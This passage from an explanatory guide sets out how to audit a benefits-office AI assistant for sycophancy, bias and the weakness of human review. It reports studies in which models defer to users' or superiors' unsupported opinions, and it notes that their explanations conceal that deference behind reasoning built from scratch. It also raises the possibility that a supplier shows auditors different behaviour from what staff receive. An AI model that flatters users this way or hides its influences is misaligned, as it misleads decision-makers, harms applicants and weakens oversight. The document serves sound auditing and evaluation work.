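The auditor can also work backwards from a change in the assistant's estimate to the caseworker accuracy that would justify it. An increase from 40 to 57 per cent is justified if caseworkers are correct about 67 per cent of the time, and a fall from 40 to 28 per cent is justified if they are correct about 63 per cent of the time. If the office's caseworkers are correct less often than that, the assistant gives their views too much weight.

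To find out how often caseworkers' initial leanings are right, the auditor can give them files whose correct outcome experienced staff have established, and ask them to record which way they lean before they see the assistant's output. With 200 files, she could estimate the rate to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to tell 55 per cent from 70 per cent. She should calculate the rate separately for leanings to refuse and to approve, and for different groups of applicants, because a caseworker may be good at recognising eligible applicants and poor at recognising ineligible ones.

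The calculation is valid only if the caseworker's leaning adds information that the assistant has not already considered. It may do so if she has spoken to the applicant. If she has only read the same file, her opinion partly repeats the evidence behind the 40 per cent, and a smaller shift is justified.

Even when a system is justified in shifting its estimate toward a caseworker's leaning, she may end up counting her own opinion twice. Suppose her leanings are right 70 per cent of the time, and the system shows her an estimate of 57 per cent that already takes her leaning into account. If she uses Bayes' rule to add her leaning again, she arrives at 76 per cent, when the evidence supports 61. An office that wants a second opinion should therefore require that the estimate stay the same when a caseworker states a leaning without evidence, and let her combine the two views herself. If the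 office wants a single combined estimate, Bayes' rule is the right benchmark. The auditor should establish which the office wants before she runs the test.

### BASIL: comparing the user with a third person

Often nobody knows how reliable the user's opinion is, or the question has no agreed correct answer. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such cases. The test asks the model for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a named third person, and with the same opinion in the user's own voice ("I believe"). The third person's opinion is also evidence, so the difference between the second and third conditions shows how much extra weight the model gives to an opinion because it comes from the user.

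The test measures each shift as a change in log odds:

Shift = log(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)) − log(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁))

Here p₁ is the probability before the change in the prompt and p₂ is the probability after it. Log odds make shifts from different starting points comparable. In the benefits office, the increase from 40 to 57 per cent is a shift of 0.69, and the fall from 40 to 28 per cent is a shift of −0.54.

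Atwell and colleagues tried this on three tasks, which were predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a particular country. These were the average shifts towards the stated opinion when they asked each model directly for a percentage:

| Model | From no opinion to a third person's | From a third person's to the user's |
|---|---|---|
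| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o-mini's total shift of 0.40 would raise a probability of 40 per cent to about 50, but most of that shift also occurred when the opinion came from someone other than the user. Without the third-person condition, a simple comparison would attribute all of it to sycophancy. The smaller Llama model's answers barely changed when the opinion came from a third person, but its shift for the user's opinion would raise 40 per cent to about 68. In all six models, the user's opinion had a larger effect than a third person's, and the difference was statistically significant.

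The comparison can't show whether the assistant gave either opinion the right weight. A caseworker who has interviewed the applicant may know more than a colleague who hasn't, so the assistant could be right to favour her opinion. Mentioning only one colleague's opinion may also hint at what the user thinks, so the third-person condition could itself produce some sycophancy. If the benefits office has records of how often caseworkers are right, its auditor should use both methods.

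BASIL's other measure checks whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose the auditor adds a bank statement with regular unexplained payments to the file. She asks the assistant for three probabilities: that the applicant is ineligible before the statement arrives (40 per cent), that an ineligible applicant would have such a statement (say 40 per cent), and that an eligible one would (say 10 per cent). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the assistant should reach after seeing the statement:

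P = (0.40 × 0.40) ÷ (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 0.16 ÷ 0.22 = 0.73

The assistant's error is the difference between its answer and this calculated figure. BASIL measures whether the error grows when the user states an opinion. The calculated figure leaves out that opinion, so this measure, unlike the earlier calculation for the caseworkers, does not account for how often the user is right.

Averaging this error can hide opposite effects. For GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion lowered the typical error by only 0.01 overall. But the error rose by 0.10 in cases where the model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence, and fell by 0.10 where it had reacted too weakly. The rise is almost a mathematical certainty, since raising an estimate that is already too high makes it worse. The fall is more instructive because it means that sycophancy can accidentally bring an estimate closer to the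 right figure when the model underreacts to the evidence.

The method depends on getting consistent probabilities from the model. Atwell and colleagues found that asking directly for a percentage worked better than asking how many times out of ten the model would say that something was true. With no outside opinion in the prompt, the average error was 0.31 when they asked for a percentage and 0.43 when they asked for a count out of ten.

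### Rank and pushback

An assistant in a benefits office might defer more to managers than to trainees, but the evidence on rank is mixed. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong answer. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time, including cases in which they would have made the same mistake anyway. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. However, the models agreed more often when the wrong answer was introduced with "I believe" than with "They believe".

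A later experiment used newer models and a professional setting closer to that of the benefits office. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, told models to act as a senior associate at an accounting firm and estimate a figure in a client's accounts, such as the money set aside for customers who may not pay. In one case the client had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million. After the model gave its estimate, someone told it that the figure was too high or too low, without argument or evidence. That person was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer.

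The experiment covered 12 model settings (models with different amounts of reasoning) and 9,050 challenges. Compared with a neutral request to confirm or revise, the partner's objection significantly changed the average estimate in nine settings. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's objections each did so in seven, though the colleague's total falls to three after correcting for the 12 settings tested. The chief financial officer had much less success. When he pushed for a figure closer to the client's own, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never moved towards it.

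The requester's rank had a large effect on some of these models' estimates and little effect on others. A request from the partner moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimate further than the neutral request did, by 24% of the gap between the client's figure and the team's expectation, while a request from the colleague had no measurable effect. GPT-6 Astra's estimate barely changed, whoever made the request.

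The two experiments used different models, tasks and definitions of rank, so their results don't contradict each other. Claiming to be a professor in a quiz is different from being in charge of the work. The auditor should test the ranks that exist in the office, and also someone with an interest in the outcome, such as an applicant's paid representative.

She also needs to push the assistant in both directions. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 gave way almost only when the challenger wanted a more cautious estimate, so a test that pushed only the other way would have shown them rarely changing their answers. In accounting, caution means setting aside more money. In a benefits office, it could mean refusing a doubtful claim or not leaving an eligible person without income, and nobody can tell in advance which the assistant will treat as the safe choice.

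Small differences in wording matter too. In some challenges, Wang included a hint about a promotion or a job with the client, expecting that it might make the models more compliant. Instead, the models revised their estimates less and often reported the hint as a threat to their independence. However, an irrelevant sentence about a meeting also reduced the revisions in every setting. If the remark the auditor attributes to a manager is longer than the one she attributes to a trainee, she may mistake the effect of length for an effect of rank.

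When a model deferred to a challenger and revised its figure, its explanation usually derived the new figure from scratch using the case materials, and mentioned the challenger in only a minority of cases. A supervisor in the benefits office who reads only the final summary would see a reasoned assessment and not know that a caseworker had argued for the figure. The log therefore has to keep the whole exchange, including the model's first answer.

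Wang challenged each estimate only once. His cases had no correct answer, so the experiment measures changes in the estimates, not errors. The auditor should keep objecting for three or four turns and record when the assistant changes its estimate. If the estimate stays at 40 per cent after the first objection but reaches 57 per cent after the third, a single-objection test would miss the shift.

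### History and memory

The tests so far use a single conversation, so they miss the effect of user memory. To study this, Jain and colleagues had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, with an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models descriptions of personal conflicts, with and without a student's history, and used another model to judge whether the answers told the person describing the conflict that they had done anything wrong.

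A short user profile, of the kind that memory features produce, had the largest effect on most of the models that changed. It raised the rate of overly agreeable answers by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversation history raised its rate by 25 per cent. Neither significantly changed the rate for GPT-5.1. The auditor therefore has to test the office's own model with the type of memory that the assistant uses.

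Students asking about personal conflicts are in a very different situation from caseworkers assessing claims. A larger study found a smaller effect in the same direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, covering factual claims, moral questions and people's views of themselves, and recorded whether the claim in each message deserved agreement. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. They counted agreement as a fault only when the claim needed correcting, whereas Jain and colleagues counted overly affirming answers in general, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

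Some of the increase had nothing to do with knowing the user. Earlier conversations with a different invented person also raised inappropriate agreement, although long analytical texts slightly lowered it. In the study with students, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more agreeable even after artificial conversations that belonged to no participant. To separate these effects, the auditor can submit each file after four kinds of history. Suppose the average probabilities for files on which a suspicious caseworker is working come out like this:

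| History before the neutral question | Average probability of ineligibility |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 41% |
| Another caseworker's conversations | 45% |
| This caseworker's own conversations | 47% |

Of the 7-point increase, 1 point comes from the length of the text, 4 from exposure to caseworkers' conversations in general, and 2 from this caseworker's own views. Clearing her personal memory would leave most of the increase in place if the assistant also drew on her colleagues' conversations.

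Real histories contain applicants' personal data, so the auditor may prefer to invent some, but these must clearly reveal the caseworker's leaning. Jain and colleagues also asked two models to explain political topics. The explanations moved towards the user's views only when the model could infer those views from the history. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71 per cent of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 per cent. An invented history containing only polite requests for summaries would probably produce no shift, even if the assistant's answers shift strongly for a caseworker who has complained about self-employed applicants for months.

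### How sycophancy can create bias

An assistant that treats all applicants alike when the auditor asks neutrally can still treat them differently in use, because caseworkers' leanings differ between groups. Suppose every file has a neutral probability of 40 per cent, for groups A and B alike. Caseworkers lean to refuse 50 per cent of group B's files and 35 per cent of group A's, and lean to approve the rest. With the shifts from the earlier example, the average probabilities are:

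Group B: 0.50 × 57 + 0.50 × 28 = 42.5 per cent

Group A: 0.35 × 57 + 0.65 × 28 = 38.2 per cent

The result is a gap of about 4 points, which a neutral bias test would score as zero. The auditor can get the same figure by multiplying the difference in leanings (15 percentage points) by the distance between the assistant's two answers (29 points).

An output rule can make the gap much larger. If the assistant asks for extra documents whenever the probability is above 50 per cent, it asks nobody in a neutral test, but in use it asks 50 per cent of group B and 35 per cent of group A. The shares not asked are therefore 50 and 65 per cent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.77, below the four-fifths benchmark. The office then records the caseworkers' prejudice as a computer's assessment.

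Caseworkers' leanings may differ between groups for reasons other than prejudice. Caseworkers may have learned something relevant from interviews, and group B's applicants might more often be ineligible for reasons the files don't show. The auditor can check the leanings against files with a known outcome. If leanings to refuse are wrong more often for group B, the assistant is passing on the caseworkers' bias.

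The assistant could also react more strongly to suspicion about one group than about another. To detect this, the auditor combines the name test with the leaning test and submits each file in six versions, one for each combination of two names and three leanings. Suppose the name has no effect without a leaning, but a leaning to refuse raises the probability by 17 points under a group A name and by 22 points under a group B name. The name test alone would miss this 5-point bias, and so would a leaning test that used only one name.

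To estimate the total effect in the office, the auditor needs to know how often caseworkers express each leaning about each group. She can get a rough figure from the log of typed remarks, but it leaves out views that caseworkers convey through leading questions. She should therefore have two people code a sample of the conversations without seeing the applicants' names.

### When a model resists valid evidence

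A supplier that learns of these results may try to make the assistant less willing to change its answers. If the supplier overcorrects, the assistant will ignore caseworkers even when they are right and have the documents to prove it. An assistant that never changes its answer would score well on a test that measures only shift, because its shift is zero.

The auditor can check for over-correction by adding the bank statement to the file, with and without the caseworker's suspicion. Suppose caseworkers' leanings are right 55 per cent of the time and this suspicion has a source other than the statement. The justified probabilities, next to the answers of three faulty assistants, are:

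| Added to the file | Justified | Sycophantic | Over-corrected | Sluggish and sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Suspicion only | 45% | 57% | 40% | 57% |
| Bank statement only | 73% | 73% | 50% | 58% |
| Both | 77% | 84% | 50% | 73% |

The assistant in the last column gives a nearly correct answer when it has both the statement and the caseworker's suspicion, but only because it reacts too weakly to the statement and too strongly to the suspicion. It will do badly on the next file, where the caseworker suspects someone without any evidence. An auditor who tested only the last row would approve it.

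A model can resist pressure and still respond to evidence. In the accounting experiment, the models that resisted the client's chief financial officer had earlier moved their estimates substantially towards the client's figure when given three supporting documents. Wang suggests telling a model to treat a challenge without evidence, whoever makes it, as a request for evidence and not as a reason to revise. He did not test this instruction, so an office that adopts it should run all four versions of the file before and after adding it.

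Retraining can make a model defer less to opinions on one test but more on others. Atwell and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on its own most consistent probabilities. The extra weight it gave to the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but its response to a third person's opinion rose from almost nothing to 0.66. When they tested the same models by averaging several answers, the total shift towards the user's opinion was larger after this training than before. An auditor who repeated only the original test would report a success, although a caseworker could now get much the same result by typing "my colleague thinks she's ineligible".

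An assistant that gives no weight to bare opinions will sometimes lose useful information, for example when an experienced caseworker notices something in an interview but types only "I don't believe her". The office can recover much of this information by asking caseworkers to write down what they noticed, such as an address that differed from the one on the form. The assistant can then assess the discrepancy as evidence, and the applicant can respond to it.

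## Testing what staff do with the outputs

The auditor of the benefits office has to test whether caseworkers catch the assistant's mistakes, because a signature on a decision doesn't show that the person checked anything. Institutions usually answer concerns about bad outputs by pointing to the person who signs. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicant without human review. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

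The main reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It is hard to prove in a single case, because a caseworker who agrees with the assistant may have read the whole file or none of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that proof requires knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been. In hiring, for example, it is unclear whether the reviewer has to accept the supplier's idea of fairness. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. That is too pessimistic about factual errors, since an auditor can put errors into files herself and so know the right answer. The paper's objection is stronger where people disagree about which outcome would be fair.

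The auditor can analyse the office's logs, plant known errors in closed files, or assign files at random to staff with and without the assistant. Log analysis takes the fewest resources, but it rules out the fewest other explanations for the results.

### What the logs can show

A useful log records the assistant's output, the caseworker's decision, how long she had the file open, which attachments she opened, and what she changed in the summary. If she approved a 60-page file after 40 seconds, she can't have read it. Some simple files need only 40 seconds, so the auditor should compare files of similar length and difficulty.

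Some products don't record what staff change in their outputs. In *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* (2026), Laperruque writes that Draft One, Axon's tool for drafting police reports, avoids tracking which parts officers edit. Nobody can then use its records to find out how often officers correct its drafts.

If the log is good enough, the auditor can use the output rule to measure the assistant's influence. With a threshold of 0.25, applicants at 0.24 and 0.26 are almost alike, but only those at 0.24 get the recommendation. Suppose that, without asking for more documents, caseworkers approved 90 per cent of 400 files just below the threshold and 70 per cent of 400 files just above it. The recommendation probably accounts for most of the 20-point difference, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 25 points.

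This comparison fails if caseworkers can move a file across the threshold, for example by rewording a remark until the probability falls. It also doesn't cover files far from the threshold or show whether the recommendations were right.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Managers often cite the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that staff decide against. They may read a low rate as a sign that the assistant is accurate, while a critic may see a rubber stamp. The number is compatible with both. It combines two kinds of override:

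Override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × share of those that staff overrule) + (share that are right × share of those that staff overrule)

Here are two invented offices in which staff never overrule a correct recommendation:

| Per 1,000 files | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff overrule | 40 | 40 |
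| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong recommendations that staff accept | 0 | 160 |

Sycophancy can lower the override rate further. Suppose the assistant disagrees with caseworkers on 200 of 1,000 files when they don't tell it their views. If they enter their leanings first, and the assistant changes its answer to match theirs on 150 of those files, only 50 disagreements remain. The override rate can then be at most 5 per cent, even though staff haven't checked the outputs any more carefully and the assistant may have become less accurate.

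The remedy is to record the caseworker's view before she sees the output, in a field the assistant cannot read. Suppose caseworkers do this for 1,000 files and disagree with the assistant on 200. They then switch to its answer in 150 and keep their own in 50. The override rate is 5 per cent, but the new records show that staff gave way in 75 per cent of disagreements.

The caseworkers may have been sensible to defer to the assistant. To find out, experienced staff re-examine the 150 files without seeing either answer. If their answers match the assistant's in 90 files and the caseworker's first answer in 60, deferring corrected 90 mistakes and caused 60. The office makes fewer mistakes overall, but its caseworkers would have decided those 60 files correctly on their own.

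Writing down an initial view can change a caseworker's behaviour. She may read the file more closely because she has to commit herself, or defend her initial view out of pride. She may also pick any answer just to get to the next screen. The auditor can limit these problems by asking for an initial view on a random sample of files, then checking whether final decisions in that sample differ from those on other files.

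### Planting known errors in closed files

Planted errors give the most direct measure of whether staff catch mistakes. In the benefits office, the test could run like this:

1. The auditor selects closed files whose correct outcome experienced staff have established, and changes the names and dates so that nobody recognises them.
2. She runs the files through the assistant and alters some of the outputs. For example, she deletes a landlord's letter from a summary, changes a monthly income, or raises a probability from 0.20 to 0.60. The attachments stay correct, so a caseworker who opens them can find the error.
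3. She decides what counts as a catch, such as correcting the fact or rejecting the recommendation for the right reason.
4. She mixes the altered files with a larger number of unaltered ones and puts them all in the normal queue.
5. She removes the files before the office sends any letters or payments, and tells the staff the results.

Staff should know that a test will take place sometime in the coming months and that the office will not use it to judge individuals. The warning may make them more careful than usual, which would inflate the measured catch rate.

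Suppose the auditor plants 50 errors and staff catch 15, which is 30 per cent. With so few errors, she should report a range. The score interval is more reliable than the simplest formula in small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If staff catch 15 of 50 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 19 to 44 per cent. Even at the top of that range, staff miss more than half of the errors.

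She can use the result to estimate how many errors remain after review. If the assistant had the same 9 per cent error rate as the Home Office's asylum summaries and staff caught 30 per cent of the errors, 6.3 per cent of files would still contain an error when the caseworker signed them. In an office with 20,000 files a year, that is 1,260 files, or between about 1,000 and 1,460 if she allows for the uncertainty in the catch rate. The estimate is reliable only if planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones, so she should model them on mistakes the assistant has made.

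The unaltered files disguise the altered ones, and they also let auditors measure how often staff object wrongly. If staff wrongly object to 45 of 450 unaltered files, their false alarm rate is 10 per cent, and catching 30 per cent of the altered files shows some ability to tell good outputs from bad. If they also object to 30 per cent of the unaltered files, they are doing no better than guessing.

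The auditor may also want to know whether staff catch errors equally well for different groups. Fifty planted errors are too few for that. If staff caught 10 of 25 errors that harmed group A (40 per cent) and 5 of 25 that harmed group B (20 per cent), chance could easily explain the difference (z = 1.5). She would need about 80 errors per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that large. If a few caseworkers handle most of the files, she would need more, because results from the same person tend to be similar.

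The test should include some errors that agree with the caseworker's leaning and others that contradict it. People may scrutinise an output that surprises them but accept one that confirms their suspicion, so a test made up only of surprising errors would make the office look better at catching errors than it is.

### Assigning files at random

An assistant can improve decisions even if staff miss most of its errors, because it may make fewer errors than they would make alone. Only a comparison with unaided work can show whether it improves them. The auditor randomly assigns each file to a caseworker who uses the assistant or to one who doesn't. Experienced staff later establish the correct outcomes without knowing which files were handled with the assistant.

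Such trials need many files. Suppose staff decide 60 of 500 files wrongly without the assistant and 45 of 500 with it. The error rate falls from 12 to 9 per cent, a quarter fewer mistakes, but z is only about 1.5, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, the auditor needs about 1,630 files in each group. Alternatively, two caseworkers can decide every file independently, one with the assistant and one without, with the office acting on only one of the two decisions. The auditor can then compare the paired decisions using McNemar's test, which usually requires fewer files.

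Every caseworker should work both with and without the assistant, in random order. Otherwise a difference between fast and slow teams could look like an effect of the assistant. The auditor also has to compare error rates by group, since a lower average error rate can hide more mistakes about a minority of applicants.

### Experiments with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that used random assignment to study what happens when a tool favours one group. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers used the results to train tools that predicted who would perform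 well. A "generic" version took account of gender and nationality, and a "fair" version did not.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one applicant from each pair. Some had the generic tool, some had the fair one, and some had none. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

They often went against the tools' advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the tool's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias.

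The biased advice still affected who was successful. Without a tool, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair tool. With the generic tool, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic tool also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair tool did not reduce nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences.

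A high override rate is therefore no more reassuring than a low one. Even when reviewers reject nearly half of a tool's recommendations, its remaining influence accumulates across decisions if it always pushes in the same direction.

The researchers warned professionals using the generic tool that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but the warning made little difference. These professionals were as likely to follow their tool as others were to follow the fair one. Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest one reason is that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate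 it.

People followed the advice much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI recommendations. For each job, each participant saw five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate whom the researchers included to disguise the study's purpose.

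According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, they favoured whichever group it favoured. When it was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90 per cent of the time.

Only the fifth candidate lacked the qualifications, so participants who followed the AI rarely had to choose anyone unsuitable. The experiment is therefore a good model of a recruiter with several suitable candidates, but a poorer model of a caseworker whose files contain evidence against the recommendation.

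The two experiments also used different participants, tasks and forms of advice, so the benefits office can't adopt a rate from either. Both showed that a person who was fair without the tool may stop being fair with it. Wilson and colleagues add that the advice could sway even people who thought it was poor or unimportant, so a staff survey about trust in the assistant can't replace a test.

### What reviewers know about a flag

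A reviewer can't assess a recommendation properly without knowing the reason for it. Reviewers lacked that information in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The authority used a risk model to select applications for checks, and the applicant's nationality was one of the factors in the score. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that an official had to review each high-risk application by hand but was not told why the model had given it a high score.

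The official could not tell whether the parent had been flagged for a discrepancy in her income or for her nationality. He knew only that the system had marked her as a risk, which may have made an ordinary mistake on a form look like fraud. An auditor should have asked to see the reviewer's screen, because if she had asked only whether a person reviewed every flag, the answer "yes" would have been true but misleading.

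Showing staff the reasons for an output is not a sufficient safeguard, though. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic tool influenced professionals even though they saw a grade for each characteristic, including gender and nationality. The benefits office can measure whether explanations help staff catch errors by showing the assistant's reasons to a random half of the staff in the planted-error test. If both halves catch the same share of errors, the explanations may be making the system look more accountable without improving the review.

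### Conflicting evidence on sycophantic advice

In the experiments with biased advice, everyone received recommendations that favoured the same groups, whereas a sycophantic assistant gives each caseworker advice closer to what she already thinks. Two large studies from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about how this affects people.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where most outsiders thought they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

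The sycophantic replies made people more certain that they were right. In the live chats, their average rating of how right they were was about one point (25 per cent) higher on a seven-point scale, and they were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect on their judgments.

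In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people each complete 10 of 30 decision tasks, which included estimating a tax bill, investing money and choosing how much to give to a stranger. Participants said what they were leaning towards, then either chatted with an AI for a few minutes or went straight to their decision.

The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet people who had used it moved away from their leanings. Without a chat, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). The chat narrowed that distance by 0.22, or about a fifth. In tasks with a correct answer, the chat also made people more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per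 cent had expected the chat to push people further apart.

The studies differ in what they compared, what they asked people to do, and what they measured:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Endorsing AI against critical AI | Typical AI against no AI |
| Task | Judging one's own part in a conflict | Mostly economic choices and estimates |
| Main outcome | Belief in being right, willingness to make amends | The choice itself |

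The choice of comparison matters most. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval, so their results can't show whether people would have been less sure of themselves without an AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's results can show this for their economic tasks. They also tested a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. With 77 per cent of its considerations supporting the user, it no longer moved people significantly away from their leanings. Both studies suggest that greater sycophancy pushes people towards their existing view, but in the economic tasks, useful information in the chat seems to have outweighed that push.

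Findings on confidence also agree to some extent. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain of their final choice. The more sycophantic version increased certainty further but reduced errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. An office that measured only its caseworkers' confidence might therefore choose the assistant that reduces errors less.

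The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high for decisions with only two options. If a chat just makes people's answers more random, opposing groups can appear to move closer together, and Conlon and Schwardmann found signs of this in their three yes-or-no tasks. When they used people's stated certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the overall effect fell to 0.13, which was still a movement away from people's leanings. Caseworkers often face yes-or-no decisions, so the smaller figure is a safer guide.

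Neither study settles the question for caseworkers, who judge other people's claims under legal rules, perhaps hundreds of times a month. On a routine file, a caseworker is like someone estimating a tax bill, and an assistant that mentions facts she overlooked may help her. Once she has accused an applicant of lying, her own conduct is at stake, and she is more like the people defending themselves in a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves warn that sycophancy may do more harm when people's identity or ego is involved.

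The benefits office can find out by recording leanings and assigning files at random to three conditions. Suppose caseworkers refuse these shares of applications:

| Condition | Caseworker leaned to refuse | Caseworker leaned to approve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 80% | 15% | 65 points |
| Assistant that cannot see the leaning | 70% | 18% | 52 points |
| Assistant that can see the leaning | 76% | 16% | 60 points |

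Caseworkers with opposing leanings end up 5 points closer together with an assistant that sees their leaning than with no assistant, but 8 points further apart than with an assistant that can't see it. An auditor with good data could report that the assistant that sees the leaning reduces caseworkers' prejudices if she ran only the first comparison, or that it reinforces them if she ran only the second. She also has to check the decisions against known outcomes, because moving away from a leaning is an improvement only when the leaning was wrong.

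New caseworkers may be at greater risk from a sycophantic assistant because they have more mistaken ideas for it to confirm. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave 24 students two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, and two chatbots to help find them. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied more often on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse, but 71 per cent noticed no difference between the chatbots.

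The experiment was small, had no group without a chatbot, and probably exaggerates how much a less sycophantic assistant would help. The researchers gave the system the solutions so it could identify each student's misconceptions, whereas the benefits office's assistant doesn't know which applicants are eligible. Still, the students didn't notice the sycophancy, which is a good reason to include trainees in the planted-error test and not to treat an absence of complaints as evidence that the assistant is sound.

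### A concern about police and prosecutors

Laperruque argues that sycophancy could distort police work. He worries that tools will describe an officer's use of force as justified, support an investigator's suspicion of a particular suspect, or lead prosecutors to withhold evidence that they must disclose to the defence. He suggests this could happen because officers will prefer tools that present them favourably, and suppliers will then train their products on those preferences.

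Laperruque argues that this could happen, but presents no case in which a police tool behaved this way and no data showing that suppliers train their products on officers' ratings. The concern is still worth testing, because an officer who describes his own use of force has a personal stake in the account, like the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Another reason to test it is that someone in prison may have little chance of discovering that a summary left out a witness.

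Laperruque calls for independent tests and suggests that it may be best to pause buying and using the tools. A police force could begin with closed cases where an inquiry has established what happened. It would have the tool draft each report twice, once from the account of the officer involved and once from that of an uninvolved colleague, and compare both drafts with the inquiry's findings. If the product doesn't track edits, the force would have to save the first drafts itself to see what officers then correct.

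## Checking that the tested system is the one in use

Audit results describe the assistant as it was on the day of the test, including its instructions, documents and settings. If the supplier moves to a new base model the following week, caseworkers are using a system nobody has audited. Most such mismatches are accidental and can be found by checking good records. A supplier could also deliberately give the auditor different answers from the ones caseworkers get, and the supplier's own records offer little protection against that.

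### Innocent causes of a mismatch

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that the company hosting a language model can change its weights, safety rules or servers without changing the name customers use to request it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5's behaviour changed dramatically between tests in mid-August and early October under the same model name. A dated identifier, which should fix the version, is safer but may not be a complete safeguard. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect in GPT-4o that was strong in May 2026 but absent from all eight repeat runs in June, under the same dated identifier. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update, but this is a single case based on eight runs in each month.

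Faults can change a system too. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, affecting 16 per cent of requests to one model at the peak. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a provider may also serve a smaller or compressed version of the model the customer pays for, intentionally or not. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that if the provider does this for only some requests, no single answer will reveal it.

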